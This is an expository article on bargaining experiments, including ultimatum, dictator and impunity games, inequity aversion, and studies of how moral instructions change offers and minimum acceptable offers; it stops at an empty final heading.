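# Moral and self-interested wording in bargaining experiments

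## The ultimatum game and how its results are measured

In a bargaining experiment, people divide real money under rules the experimenter sets in advance. Some researchers have added moral language to the instructions, for instance by asking a player which offer would be morally right, and others have reminded players to look after their own interests. Researchers have tested such wording in several games, including the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982 and which is now one of the most heavily used games in the social sciences.

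In the ultimatum game, two strangers divide a sum of money called the pie, for example 10 euros. An experimenter assigns them at random to the roles of proposer and responder, and neither learns who the other is. The proposer offers the responder part of the pie, say 3 euros. If the responder accepts, she gets 3 euros and the proposer keeps 7. If she refuses, both get nothing. She cannot make a counter-offer.

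If both players care only about their own money and each knows this about the other, the responder will accept an offer of 1 euro, because rejecting it would leave her with 0. She will accept any larger offer for the same reason. The proposer can foresee this, so he offers 1 euro and keeps 9. There is also a second solution, in which he offers nothing and she accepts, since an offer of 0 leaves her indifferent. In both solutions the proposer keeps all or nearly all of the money.

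### What players do

Hardly anyone plays this way. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) pooled 875 offers from earlier experiments. About 71% of the offers were between 40% and 50% of the total, or 4 to 5 euros out of 10. Fewer than 4% were below 20%, and almost none were above half. Half is the most common offer in most studies, and in a 1986 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 75% of the 115 proposers offered exactly half.

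Larger sums reduce the share offered only slightly. In an Indonesian experiment that Fehr and Schmidt include, the sum to be divided was worth about three months of the players' income, and 57% of offers still fell between 40% and 50%. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4%. The share offered fell as the sum grew, but by less than six percentage points between the smallest sum and the largest. Average offers vary more between single studies, from 26% among 21 players in Peru to 51% among 11 players in Japan.

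The usual rule of thumb is that responders refuse offers under about 20% or 25% of the pie, though Otto and Dittmer put the threshold for most responders much higher, at around 40%. In the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, responders refused 16.2% of offers. That is a share of the offers proposers actually made, and since proposers seldom offer 1 or 2 out of 10, it is a poor guide to how many responders would refuse such an offer.

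### Asking for a threshold

Most responders would never see a low offer, so experimenters can ask each responder beforehand for her minimum acceptable offer, the smallest amount she says she will take. If she states 3 and the proposer has offered 2, both get nothing; if he has offered 4, she gets 4. Her answer therefore affects what both players receive, and the experimenter learns something from every responder.

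In the strategy method, the responder commits to a complete plan before she knows the proposer's offer. She either marks "accept" or "refuse" for every possible offer or gives a single cutoff. The cutoff is quicker, but it forces her to accept everything above it, so it misses the few responders who refuse offers of more than half.

In the ultimatum game, the way responders' decisions are collected seems to matter quite a lot, although in theory it should not, since the payoffs are the same. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders accept less often when they must commit in advance. Chen and Schonger (2023) tested this directly in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, with 156 online workers who split 50 cents in pairs. Half the responders were assigned to answer the offer they received, and half to decide on every possible offer in advance. The proposers did not know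 which kind of responder they had. Acceptance was about 92% among responders who answered an actual offer and about 72% among those who decided in advance.

Chen and Schonger explain this by arguing that the two procedures are equivalent only if players care about nothing except money. Suppose a responder likes to think of herself as someone who would not put up with an offer of 1. Under the strategy method, she can enjoy saying so at almost no cost, because an offer of 1 will probably never arrive. If she actually receives that offer, she has to give up the money to reject it.

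The size of the gap is unsettled. Chen and Schonger separately pooled published ultimatum experiments and found average offers of about 41% under either method, but acceptance rates about 20 percentage points lower under the strategy method. The gap shrank to 10 points when they weighted each experiment by its number of observations, and was no longer distinguishable from zero when they weighted by citations. Only six of the strategy-method experiments had reported an acceptance rate.

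Evidence from other games points the other way. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons across many games. They counted 16 with no difference between the methods, four with a clear difference and nine with mixed results. Where players could punish one another, they punished less when they decided in advance. Refusing an offer is a kind of punishment, so the ultimatum game looks like an exception. The survey also found no case in which a difference between treatments appeared under the strategy method but not when players responded directly. This is reassuring for comparisons of two sets of instructions within one method, but it doesn't justify comparing a threshold from one experiment with a refusal rate from another.

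### Games without the power to punish

A proposer who offers 5 of the 10 euros may want to be fair, or may fear that the responder would refuse a lower offer, such as 2. The dictator game separates these motives by removing the option to refuse. One player divides the 10 euros, and the other receives whatever is left. A purely self-interested dictator would keep all the money.

Many dictators give something, but less than proposers do. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021), in *Social preferences across different populations*, combined 96 results from ultimatum games and 144 from dictator games. The average offer was 41.5% in the ultimatum game and 25.3% in the dictator game. They call the extra amount that proposers offer to avoid a refusal a "strategic gift". Its size seems to depend on where people live. They estimated a gap of about 18 points in the most economically developed countries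 in the sample and 6 points in the least developed, where it was not statistically significant.

In the impunity game, the responder can still refuse an offer, but refusing reduces only her own payoff. If the proposer offers 2 and she refuses, she gets nothing and he keeps his 8. Because refusing can't hurt him or make the outcome more equal, the game is useful for studying refusals that have some other purpose.

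### Three ordinary explanations

Fear of refusal, the first thing most economists would reach for, makes fair offers a matter of prudence. It explains the proposer's behaviour only if responders really do refuse low offers, which then needs an explanation of its own. The leading one is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs as such. Fehr and Schmidt wrote it as a formula. If player *i* receives *x*ᵢ and the other player receives *x*ⱼ, then player *i*'s satisfaction is

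*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α · max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β · max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

α measures how much a player minds getting less than the other player, and β how much she minds getting more. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind getting less at least as much as getting more, and that β lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a responder with an α of 0.5 is offered 2 out of 10 euros. If she accepts, the proposer keeps 8, so she is 6 behind and her satisfaction is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Refusing would leave them both with nothing and her satisfaction at 0, so she refuses. With an offer of 3, she would be 4 behind and her satisfaction would be 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so she would accept. In general, she refuses any share of the pie below α/(1 + 2α), which for her is 25%, or 2.50 euros. The threshold rises with α but never reaches one half, so nobody in this model refuses an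 equal split.

The same arithmetic shows how far fear of refusal can go. As Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, recount, Fehr and Schmidt supposed that 30% of people have an α of 0, another 30% have 0.5, another 30% have 1 and the remaining 10% have 4. Here is what a proposer who cares only about money can expect from such responders if he offers whole euros:

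| Offer out of 10 | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.70 |
| 2 | 30% | 2.40 |
| 3 | 60% | 4.20 |
| 4 | 90% | 5.40 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 |

His best offer is 4, which is close to the average offer from real proposers, and generosity plays no part in his choice. Fehr and Schmidt chose those percentages to match earlier ultimatum results, so this result isn't independent evidence for the theory. But it shows that an offer of 4 is weak evidence of the proposer's kindness.

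Fear of refusal probably doesn't fully explain proposers' offers, though. Some people give money in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (Capraro, 2018) also cites an experiment by Lin and Sunder in which 60% of proposers offered more than the amount that would have earned them the most. Some of that excess might be a safety margin against refusal.

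Nunnari and Pozzi pooled 289 estimates of how strongly people dislike inequality, taken from 40 articles, and found an average α of 0.467 and an average β of 0.331. A responder with the average α would refuse anything under about 2.40 out of 10, which agrees with the rule of thumb. The estimates vary widely, however. Around 40% of the published values of α were zero or negative, and researchers obtained larger values from games in which players respond to one another than from choices that one person makes alone. If α measured only a dislike of unequal payoffs, one would not expect it to differ between these two settings.

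The formula predicts dictators' choices less accurately. Each euro a dictator gives away costs him one euro and narrows the gap by two, so the formula predicts that he gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Real dictators often give an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged this, and suggested that for some people the dislike of being ahead does not increase linearly with the gap.

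Another motive for refusing is spite, the wish to come out ahead of the other player even at a cost to oneself. A spiteful responder hates being behind and enjoys being ahead, which means a positive α and a negative β in the formula. If she is offered 2, her calculation is the same as the inequity-averse responder's, because β doesn't apply when she is behind, so their refusals look the same. The difference appears when she plays the dictator. Capraro describes work by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, who found people who refuse low offers as responders and give nothing as dictators, which is hard to reconcile with a love of equality.

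Neither motive can explain a refusal in the impunity game. For the responder with an α of 0.5, accepting the same offer of 2 still gives a satisfaction of −1. Refusing now leaves her with 0 while the proposer keeps 8, which lowers her satisfaction to −4. Whatever the value of α, refusing costs her money and puts her further behind. If people refuse anyway, they must care about something that the formula leaves out.

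The formula doesn't account for players' reactions to each other's intentions, which Fehr and Schmidt knew about but omitted to keep the mathematics manageable. It also has no term for what a player thinks is right. Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude in *Social Preferences*, a review of the field, that a large majority of people care about more than their own gain. But a person might refuse 2 out of 10 because she dislikes the inequality or because she believes it is wrong to accept such an offer, and the refusal looks the same in both cases. Economists call the second motive a moral preference, meaning a willingness to give up money to do what one thinks is right, beyond any concern for how the money is distributed.

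### Why the wording matters

One way to look for moral preferences is to mention morality to the players and see whether they behave differently. This is difficult because every experiment already uses words. The experimenter has to choose what to call the players and the two possible answers, and what to ask the person who decides.

Economists have usually tried to keep the wording of these games neutral. When Cochard and colleagues chose studies for their comparison, they left out ultimatum games that called the players "seller" and "buyer", and dictator games that called the recipient a "partner", on the grounds that such names can influence decisions. Experimenters compare the loaded version of a game with a neutral baseline, which is the same game with neither a moral nor a self-interested instruction.

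Small changes in wording may matter. In a laboratory experiment with 418 people, Chen and Schonger changed two words for some of the players, calling the proposer the "dictator" and the respondent the "subject". With the ordinary words, responders who decided in advance were 18 percentage points less likely to accept than those who answered an actual offer. With the loaded words, the gap was 27 points. The nine-point difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that wording has the same effect under both methods. A fair test changes only the wording and keeps the same game, the same size of pie, and the same way for the responder to answer.

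Researchers have departed from the neutral baseline in several ways that are easily confused. Capraro asked people, "What do you think is the morally right offer?", which asks for an opinion without committing anyone to act on it. Telling players to decide by what they think is morally right, by contrast, concerns the choice itself. In *Do self-talk phrases affect behavior in ultimatum games?*, Frey, De Mulder and colleagues (2022) had some players silently repeat "Let me keep my own interests in mind" before they chose. An experimenter can also keep the question the same but rename the act, so that a responder "reduces" the other player's payoff instead of "rejecting" an offer.

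The first question for each wording is whether offers and minimum acceptable offers differ from the neutral baseline, and by how much. If they do, the harder question is whether the wording brought out something the players already cared about or whether they merely guessed from it what answer the experimenter wanted.

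## Asking what is right and asking what people will do

An experimenter can ask people whether it would be right to offer 3 out of 10 euros, which is a normative question. She can give a proposer 10 euros, ask how much he offers and pay both players according to his answer, which is a choice question. She can also ask how many proposers offer 3 euros, or what someone thinks he would offer if he played. These are predictive questions, and she can check the answers by watching people play.

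The answers measure different things, though they are easy to confuse because they are all amounts out of 10. A man can think 5 is right, expect most people to offer 4 and offer 4 himself without contradicting himself or being a hypocrite. His answer to the normative question is evidence of what he thinks about offers, not a measure of how he bargains.

### Personal, injunctive and descriptive norms

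Researchers use the word "norm" for several of the things that such questions bring out. Suppose a proposer thinks half is the right offer, which is his personal norm. He also believes that other people would disapprove of any offer under 4, which is an injunctive norm, and that most proposers offer 4, which is a descriptive norm. If he offers 4, he falls short of his personal norm but complies with the other two. Someone who saw only the offer couldn't tell whether he was following either of those norms or was just afraid that the responder would refuse 3.

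Researchers need a separate question to measure each norm. "What do you think is the morally right offer?" measures the personal norm. "What do most people think is right?" measures the injunctive norm. Its wording is just as moral, but the answer is a prediction about other people's opinions. "What do most proposers offer?" measures the descriptive norm.

Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, found across a series of economic games that people's own views of what is right (personal norms) are distinct from what they take to be the common view (social norms). The two kinds of norm, together with the money at stake, predicted behaviour well. Personal norms are therefore worth asking about, but the answers leave out the other influences on what people do.

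### Asking for a just division

Asking people which divisions are just goes back at least to Yaari and Bar-Hillel's *On Dividing Justly* (1984). They wanted to test theories of distributive justice and argued that the evidence for such a test is people's moral judgements, ideally those that disinterested people make on reflection.

In their best-known problem, Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and both care only about getting as much of a certain vitamin as possible. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from each grapefruit and each avocado. Respondents chose among five ways of dividing the fruit "if the division is to be just". Of the 163 respondents, 82% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith all the other fruit, which gives each man 800 milligrams. Only 8% gave each man half of the grapefruit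 and half of the avocados.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then made Smith's body less efficient at using the fruit. When he got 20 milligrams of vitamin from each one, 82% of a new group still equalised the vitamins, although this left Jones with only 4 grapefruit. When Smith got 9.1 milligrams, equality would have left Jones with 2, and just 38% chose it. Another version kept the original numbers but used them to describe tastes, so that Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and Smith up to 50 cents for either fruit. The share choosing the 8-grapefruit division fell from 82% to 28%, and the most popular answer gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados.

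These answers follow reasons, since they change when the recipients' needs change and again when tastes replace needs. However, nobody who answered stood to gain any fruit. Herreiner and Puppe (2007) note that critics often object that fairness questionnaires give people too little incentive. They reply that their own respondents acted as impartial arbiters, who wouldn't benefit from the division anyway. That is a good defence of a questionnaire about justice, but it doesn't help predict what Jones would do if he had to bargain with Smith, because Jones has a stake in the outcome.

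### The morally right offer in the ultimatum game

In a preliminary study for the paper that tested moral preferences, Capraro put normative questions into the ultimatum game. He recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them the instructions for an ordinary ultimatum game over 10 cents with only the last line changed. He asked proposers for the morally right offer instead of the amount they wanted to offer, and he asked responders for "the morally right minimum offer for you to accept" instead of their minimum acceptable offer.

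Of 177 people, 92% named half as the morally right offer. Of 176 people, 72% named half as the morally right minimum.

The 92% may be a little high. Before the last line, everyone had to answer comprehension questions, one of which asked which offer Person A "should make in order to equalize" the two players' gains. The survey ended for anyone who got that question wrong, so everyone who reached the moral question had just picked 5 cents in reply to a question containing the word "should". Capraro's paid players answered the same comprehension question, so this matters less for comparisons with them.

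A responder can read the question about the minimum as asking either which offers she would be wrong to accept or how little a proposer can decently offer her. A responder who answers "half" in the second sense hasn't said what she ought to do if she gets less.

Capraro's paper also reports how people played for money. In his main experiment, 575 people played both roles, and he grouped them by their choices in another game. The average offer in each group ranged from 44% to 50% of the pie, and the average minimum acceptable offer from 34% to 41%.

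The 72% and the 34% to 41% don't show that people demand far less than they think right, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of the money. Comparing them requires an average judgement, which the paper doesn't give, but we can work out its limits. If 92% of people name 5 as the right offer and all the others name 0, the average is 4.60. If all the others name 10, it is 5.40. The average judgement was therefore between 46% and 54% of the pie, which is hardly different from the paid offers of 44% to 50%.

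For the minimum, 72% named half as right. If everyone else named less than half, the average was between 3.60 and 4.72 out of 10. The lower part of that range overlaps with what responders demanded when they played for money, so these averages can't establish a gap between what people call right and what they demand.

A like-for-like comparison needs the share of paid players who chose exactly half. *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) reports this share for 819 people who played both roles, on the same website and also for 10 cents.

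| | Named half as morally right | Chose half for money |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 92% of 177 | 84% of 819 |
| Minimum acceptable offer | 72% of 176 | 49% of 819 |

The gap is about 8 percentage points for offers and 23 for minimums. Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large in groups of these sizes. But the two publications are seven years apart, and the paid players also made decisions in another game, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight.

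It makes sense that the gap is smaller for proposers. A proposer who thinks half is right also has a selfish reason to offer something close to half, since the responder may refuse a lower offer. So the fact that 84% offered half doesn't show that they did so because they thought it was right, and Capraro concluded from his main experiment that moral preferences have little to do with it. A responder who thinks half is the right minimum has no selfish reason to act on that view, because if she rejects an offer of 4, she loses the 4.

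### Judging a division and negotiating one

In Capraro's game, the moral answer and the cautious offer are both near half, so they are hard to tell apart. Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, studied a situation in which the just division clearly differs from an equal one. Two people have each earned a claim to some money, but there is no longer enough to pay both.

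Fifty-nine students in Vienna answered a questionnaire in which they imagined that two bargaining partners had always divided a budget of 2,490 according to performance, and that the budget had now shrunk to 2,050. In one version, the better performer used to receive 1,640 and the other 850. In the other version, the amounts were 1,980 and 510. The students had to say what a neutral, uninvolved arbitrator would consider a fair division.

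Another 80 students, none of whom had seen the questionnaire, negotiated over the same amounts for real money. They first competed in pairs in a 24-question general knowledge quiz, and the better scorer earned the larger claim. Each pair then rolled two dice. If the total was 11 or 12, both students received their claims in full. Otherwise they had 15 minutes to agree on a division of the 2,050 points and could make any proposals they liked. Pairs that failed to agree earned only a fee for showing up.

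Gächter and Riedl compared the results with four rules. An equal split gives each person half of the budget, whatever they claimed. The proportional rule cuts both claims by the same percentage. The equal-losses rule takes the same amount from each claim. The equal-awards rule also gives each person half, unless that is more than one of them claimed, in which case that person gets the full claim and the other gets the rest. With claims of 1,640 and 850, for instance, half of the budget is 1,025, so the weaker performer gets her full 850 and the other person gets 1,200.

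| Share of the budget going to the better performer | Claims of 1,640 and 850 | Claims of 1,980 and 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 50% |
| Equal awards | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Proportional | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Equal losses | 69.3% | 85.9% |
| Average judgement of what is fair | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| Average negotiated agreement | 57.3% | 58.5% |

The negotiators agreed to give the better performer about 8 percentage points less than the questionnaire group thought fair when the claims were moderately unequal, and about 17 points less when they were very unequal. Gächter and Riedl also checked which rule came closest to each answer. For the fairness judgements, it was most often the proportional rule, with either set of claims. When they described all four rules to a new group and asked for a ranking, 46 of 60 people put the proportional rule first. By average ranking, the agreements came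 closest to equal awards, but with the very unequal claims, 15 of the 22 agreements were nearest to an equal split.

Fairness judgments also responded more strongly to the claims than bargaining did. When Gächter and Riedl made the claims more unequal, the share that people judged fair rose by 10 points, while the share that people agreed on rose by about 1, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change. A prediction based on the questionnaire would have greatly overestimated the effect on bargaining. The claims still affected bargaining, though. In a control experiment without any claims, every pair that reached an agreement split the money equally, so having earned a larger claim raised a negotiator's share by 7 or 8 points.

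Gächter and Riedl give several reasons for the gap. If the negotiators fail to agree, both get nothing, whatever they claimed, which makes an equal split an obvious place to settle. Each negotiator also faces someone who may hold a different view of what is fair. People tend to confuse what is fair with what benefits them, and they differ in how tough and how selfish they are. Finally, judging a dispute calmly is different from being in the middle of it. Most of these reasons would apply to a negotiator who sincerely believed in the proportional rule.

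The study is an imperfect measure of the gap. The questionnaire described past performance in general terms, while the negotiators had only beaten someone in a quiz, and some of them may have thought that this deserved a smaller reward. The averages leave out the nine of 40 pairs that reached no agreement. The people who answered the questionnaire were also not the people who negotiated, so the study can't show that any negotiator departed from his own opinion of what was fair. The comparison between Capraro's moral judgements and the paid choices has the same limitation.

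### When a gap is hypocrisy

To find out whether people depart from their own judgements, an experimenter has to ask the same people both what is right and what people will do. Rustichini and Villeval (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy, power and social preferences*, did this with 83 students in Lyon. In the first session, the students marked the range of shares they considered fair in the ultimatum game, the dictator game and a third game. They also said which shares they thought most people considered fair, what they themselves would choose, and what they expected most people to choose. At least a week later, they played the games for money and then marked their fair ranges again.

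In the ultimatum game, the students who became proposers had predicted that they would offer 34.3% of the pie on average, and they offered 35%. Dictators' predictions were much less accurate. They had expected to give 26.6% on average but gave 17.8%, and 34% gave nothing, compared with the 15% who had predicted they would. Asking people to predict their own behavior therefore seems to work in the ultimatum game, probably because they consider that their offer could be refused even when no money is involved.

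Rustichini and Villeval define moral hypocrisy as the wish to look like a good person, to oneself and to others, without making the sacrifices that good behaviour requires. They say that a gap between judgement and action doesn't prove hypocrisy. Someone may sincerely report her view of fairness and then lack the willpower to act on it. Or she may think that fairness calls for an equal division but that taking more is still right, since fairness isn't the whole of morality.

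The test for hypocrisy was whether people changed their standards to suit what they had done. Dictators lowered the smallest share they called fair from 22% of the money to 15.8%, while proposers' average judgement of what was fair in the ultimatum game hardly changed. In all the games, players whose real choices fell further below their predicted ones lowered their standards more.

This is the best evidence of hypocrisy among these studies, but the students who had been on the receiving end of the dictator game also lowered the smallest share they thought it fair for a dictator to give, from 26.3% to 20.7%, even though they had taken nothing and so had nothing to excuse. Rustichini and Villeval suggest that playing for money made the dictator's power more vivid to both sides. If so, this may also explain some of the change among dictators. Rustichini and Villeval also acknowledge that they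 couldn't separate the effect of a player's decisions from the effect of having played.

A responder can consistently say that half is the right offer and then accept 3 euros out of 10. Her statement was about what the proposer should do, so she can take the money and still think he offered too little. Believing he should have offered 5 doesn't commit her to refusing, which would cost her 3 euros and him 7 without getting her the missing 2.

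She may also regard half as the best offer and 3 as a poor but tolerable one. She says 5 when asked for a single number, but Rustichini and Villeval's students could mark a range, and on average they called anything from about 25% to 58% of the pie a fair offer in the ultimatum game, which includes 3 out of 10. Even if she finds 3 unfair, rejecting it may lose her too much money. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, she would turn down 3 only if her α, the strength of her dislike of getting less than the other player, was above 0.75.

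*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) models a moral person as someone who acts as if, with some weight, other people would adopt the same strategy as hers. In this model, she feels uncomfortable if she refuses offers higher than the one she would make, as she would if she offered 3 but insisted on 5. A woman who offers 5 and accepts 3 would not feel this discomfort, because she and someone just like her would split the money equally.

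The case is harder if she said that half was the least she herself should accept, and then accepted 3, because she went against her own judgement. The 23-point gap between the two groups of online responders suggests that there are such people. She may have meant what she said but been unwilling to give up 3 euros for a principle, even if she would have given up 1. That explanation is a little less convincing for the online games, where standing by her principle would have cost her at most 4 cents. The double meaning of the question may account for more of the gap there, or she may have thought it wrong to destroy the proposer's share.

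Calling her a hypocrite would require some sign that she named half to look good, such as giving a lower figure anonymously or lowering her standard after taking the money. A proposer who says that half is right and then offers 3 because he expects the responder to take it is a better candidate, though even he may have been sincere when he said it.

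## Telling bargainers to do what is morally right

People who say that half is the right amount to offer, or the right minimum to accept, sometimes choose something else when money depends on their choice. An experimenter can try to close this gap by telling them to do what they think is right. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara did this in the second study of their 2025 paper, which is probably the most direct test yet of a moral instruction in the ultimatum game. In 2018, Capraro had concluded from a different kind of experiment that moral preferences have little influence on how people play this game, but he thought that wording that drew attention to morality might still change their behaviour, and the 2025 study tested one such wording.

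### How the experiment worked

Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara recruited 1,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants earned a £0.50 fee and made decisions about dividing £0.10. Anyone who got a comprehension question wrong couldn't go on to the game, and the analysis covers 1,030 people.

These people formed four groups of 254 to 262. Two groups played the ultimatum game and two played the impunity game, in which a refusal costs only the responder. In each game, one group read the ordinary instructions, and the other also read a request to "please decide according to what you think is morally right". Everyone took both roles in random order, making an offer as proposer and stating a minimum acceptable offer as responder. In this version of the impunity game, the proposer never learned the responder's minimum,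 so responders couldn't use a refusal to tell proposers what they thought of the offer.

Bargainers told to do what is morally right must still decide for themselves which offer that is. A player who sincerely thinks that whoever holds the money may keep it could obey the instruction and offer nothing. In the terms of the previous section, following the instruction means following one's personal norm.

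The experiment compares the moral instruction with a neutral baseline. Many people in the baseline groups presumably cared about fairness without a reminder, so the experiment measures what a moral instruction adds to the concerns that people already bring to the game. It doesn't measure the gap between people told to be moral and people told to look after themselves. If that gap were large, the self-interested instruction might have produced all of it.

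Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara preregistered the prediction that moral preferences would matter more in the impunity game for both proposers and responders. In that game, refusing an offer doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff, so proposers have no self-interested reason to be generous and responders have no reason to refuse out of spite.

### What the instruction changed

The instruction clearly changed how people played the impunity game, but its effect on the ultimatum game was small or absent. The amounts below are in pence, out of a total of 10.

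| | Neutral baseline | Moral instruction | Change (approximate 95% interval) | p-value | Chose exactly half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer | 4.79 | 4.95 | +0.16 (−0.03 to +0.34) | 0.092 | 81% → 89% |
| Ultimatum minimum | 4.04 | 3.97 | −0.08 (−0.37 to +0.21) | 0.604 | 47% → 50% |
| Impunity offer | 4.32 | 4.92 | +0.60 (+0.30 to +0.91) | below 0.001 | 66% → 78% |
| Impunity minimum | 3.39 | 4.23 | +0.84 (+0.53 to +1.16) | below 0.001 | 37% → 56% |

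The changes are Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's own estimates, which can differ by a hundredth from the gap between the rounded averages. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the change and roughly covers the true effects that would fit the data. Relative to the spread of people's choices, the instruction raised offers in the impunity game by about 0.37 standard deviations and minimums by about 0.47. The corresponding changes in the ultimatum game were 0.15 and −0.05. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

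The impunity results rule out one explanation of the ultimatum results, that nobody read the instruction. People from the same website changed their choices a good deal when they read the same words in the impunity game. A direct test also supports the difference between the games. The instruction raised offers by 0.45 pence more in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game (interval 0.11 to 0.78), and the difference for minimums was 0.92 pence (interval 0.49 to 1.35).

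A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment could not detect one. The two ultimatum results differ in this respect. For responders' minimums, the data rule out a rise of more than about 0.21 pence, or 0.13 standard deviations. The average would have risen by 0.96 pence if every responder had insisted on exactly half, so the instruction achieved at most about a fifth of that. A fall is harder to rule out, and could be as large as 0.37 pence, or 0.22 standard deviations.

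The average ultimatum offers can't distinguish an instruction that had no effect from one that made every proposer split the money equally. The baseline average was already 4.79 pence, so it would have risen by only 0.21 pence if everyone had offered exactly half. The data rule out a rise only if it is more than 0.34 pence, or 0.32 standard deviations.

The share of equal offers is a more sensitive measure here. It rose from 81% to 89%, and a simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01. The standard deviation of offers also fell from 1.20 to 0.93. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara tested the averages and reported no effect on ultimatum offers. The comparison of proportions was chosen after the results were known, so it deserves less trust than a planned test. Still, "no effect" is probably too strong for proposers, because the instruction may well have moved some of the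 few who weren't already offering half.

### When the right offer is also the profitable one

Most proposers had offered half before anyone mentioned morality to them, partly because half was the most profitable offer. This left little room for an instruction to raise offers, which researchers call a ceiling effect.

A proposer who cares only about money would earn more by offering the baseline responders 5 pence than 4, because 47% of them set their minimum at exactly 5. If he offers 5, all but the few who demand more than half accept, and he earns about 5 pence on average. If he offers 4, at most 53% accept, and he earns 6 pence from each of them, or no more than 3.2 pence on average.

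He might hope to do better with a very low offer, since he keeps 9 pence whenever someone accepts 1. The published averages rule this out too. Suppose he offers some amount *k* below half, and a fraction *q* of responders accept it. Those responders have minimums of *k* or less, 47% have a minimum of 5, and nobody's minimum can be above 10. The average minimum therefore can't exceed

0.47 × 5 + *q* × *k* + (0.53 − *q*) × 10

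The actual average was 4.04. Rearranging gives *q* × (10 − *k*) ≤ 3.61, where the left-hand side is the proposer's average earnings. So no offer below half could have earned him more than about 3.6 pence on average, however the other responders' minimums were distributed. An offer of 6 or more leaves him with at most 4.

A selfish proposer who understood his situation would therefore offer 5. So would a proposer who thinks that half is morally right, as 92% of the people Capraro questioned did. Telling the selfish proposer to do the right thing can't change his offer, though it might change his reason for making it, which the experiment doesn't record. In the impunity game, the profitable offer is 0 but the right offer is still half, and there the instruction did raise offers.

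A proposer doesn't know these figures when he decides, but he only needs to suspect that many people will refuse 4. Everyone in this experiment also played as a responder, which must have made refusals easier to imagine. In the two baseline groups, 81% offered half when the responder could punish them and 66% did when she couldn't, which suggests that people took the risk of refusal into account.

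The morally right offer and the most profitable offer sometimes differ. With the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, for instance, a selfish proposer does best by offering 4. Capraro's review describes real cases in which the two match and others in which they differ. Roth and colleagues ran ultimatum games in four countries in 1991 and found that the most common offer was the one that earned proposers the most, given how often responders refused. Henrich and colleagues studied 15 small-scale societies, and in most of them the most common offer was well above the most profitable one.

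Proposers in this experiment also had unusually little room to raise their offers to an equal split. Baseline proposers offered 48% of the pie on average, compared with 40.4% in the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected. A group that starts at 40% could raise its average offer by ten percentage points before reaching half, about five times as much as the baseline proposers here. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's result is therefore weak evidence about how a moral instruction would affect proposers who start with lower offers.

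### Why responders did not demand more

A ceiling effect can't explain why the instruction made so little difference to responders in the ultimatum game. Only 47% insisted on half in the baseline, and 50% did so with the instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet 72% of the people in Capraro's questionnaire had called half the morally right minimum. If the same share of this group held that view, we would expect many more people to demand half once the experimenter had told them to do what they thought was right.

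Telling an ultimatum responder to do what is morally right may give her two conflicting reasons. She may think it right to insist on a fair share but wrong to make a stranger lose money over a penny. If she weighs both, she might leave her minimum acceptable offer unchanged.

The standard deviation of responders' minimums fell from 1.80 to 1.57 with the instruction. This counts against the possibility that the instruction made some responders stricter and others more forgiving without changing the average, since that would probably have spread the minimums out. That could still have happened, though, if people with very high and very low minimums both moved towards the middle.

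A third possibility is that ultimatum responders' minimums were already about as high as moral concerns would make them. With the moral instruction, the average minimum was 3.97 in the ultimatum game and 4.23 in the impunity game, and the difference is not statistically significant. On this view, people who decide by what is right set a minimum of about 4 in either game. Ultimatum responders do so even without the instruction, out of dislike of inequality or spite, while impunity responders need the instruction. This explanation fits the figures well, but it doesn't account for why 72% of people named half as the right minimum when no money was at stake.

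Economic theory makes a sharper prediction, which the experiment doesn't support. *Social preferences or moral concerns*, by Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, combines Fehr and Schmidt's formula with the moral reasoning described earlier, in which a person gives some weight to how she would fare if others adopted her strategy. In the model, only people with some spite, their term for the dislike of being behind that α measures, refuse positive offers. But when spite is small, people with a higher moral weight offer more and demand more, so morality strengthens an existing motive.

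If the instruction had increased the weight that people gave to morality in this sense, ultimatum minimums should have risen among mildly spiteful responders. On average, they didn't. The theory could still be right, because one sentence may not change how moral people are, and very spiteful responders need not react in the same way. It also has some correlational support, since people who scored higher on a moral questionnaire in Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's first study set higher minimums. But that correlation doesn't show how people respond when an experimenter appeals to morality.

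### Higher demands where refusal changes nothing

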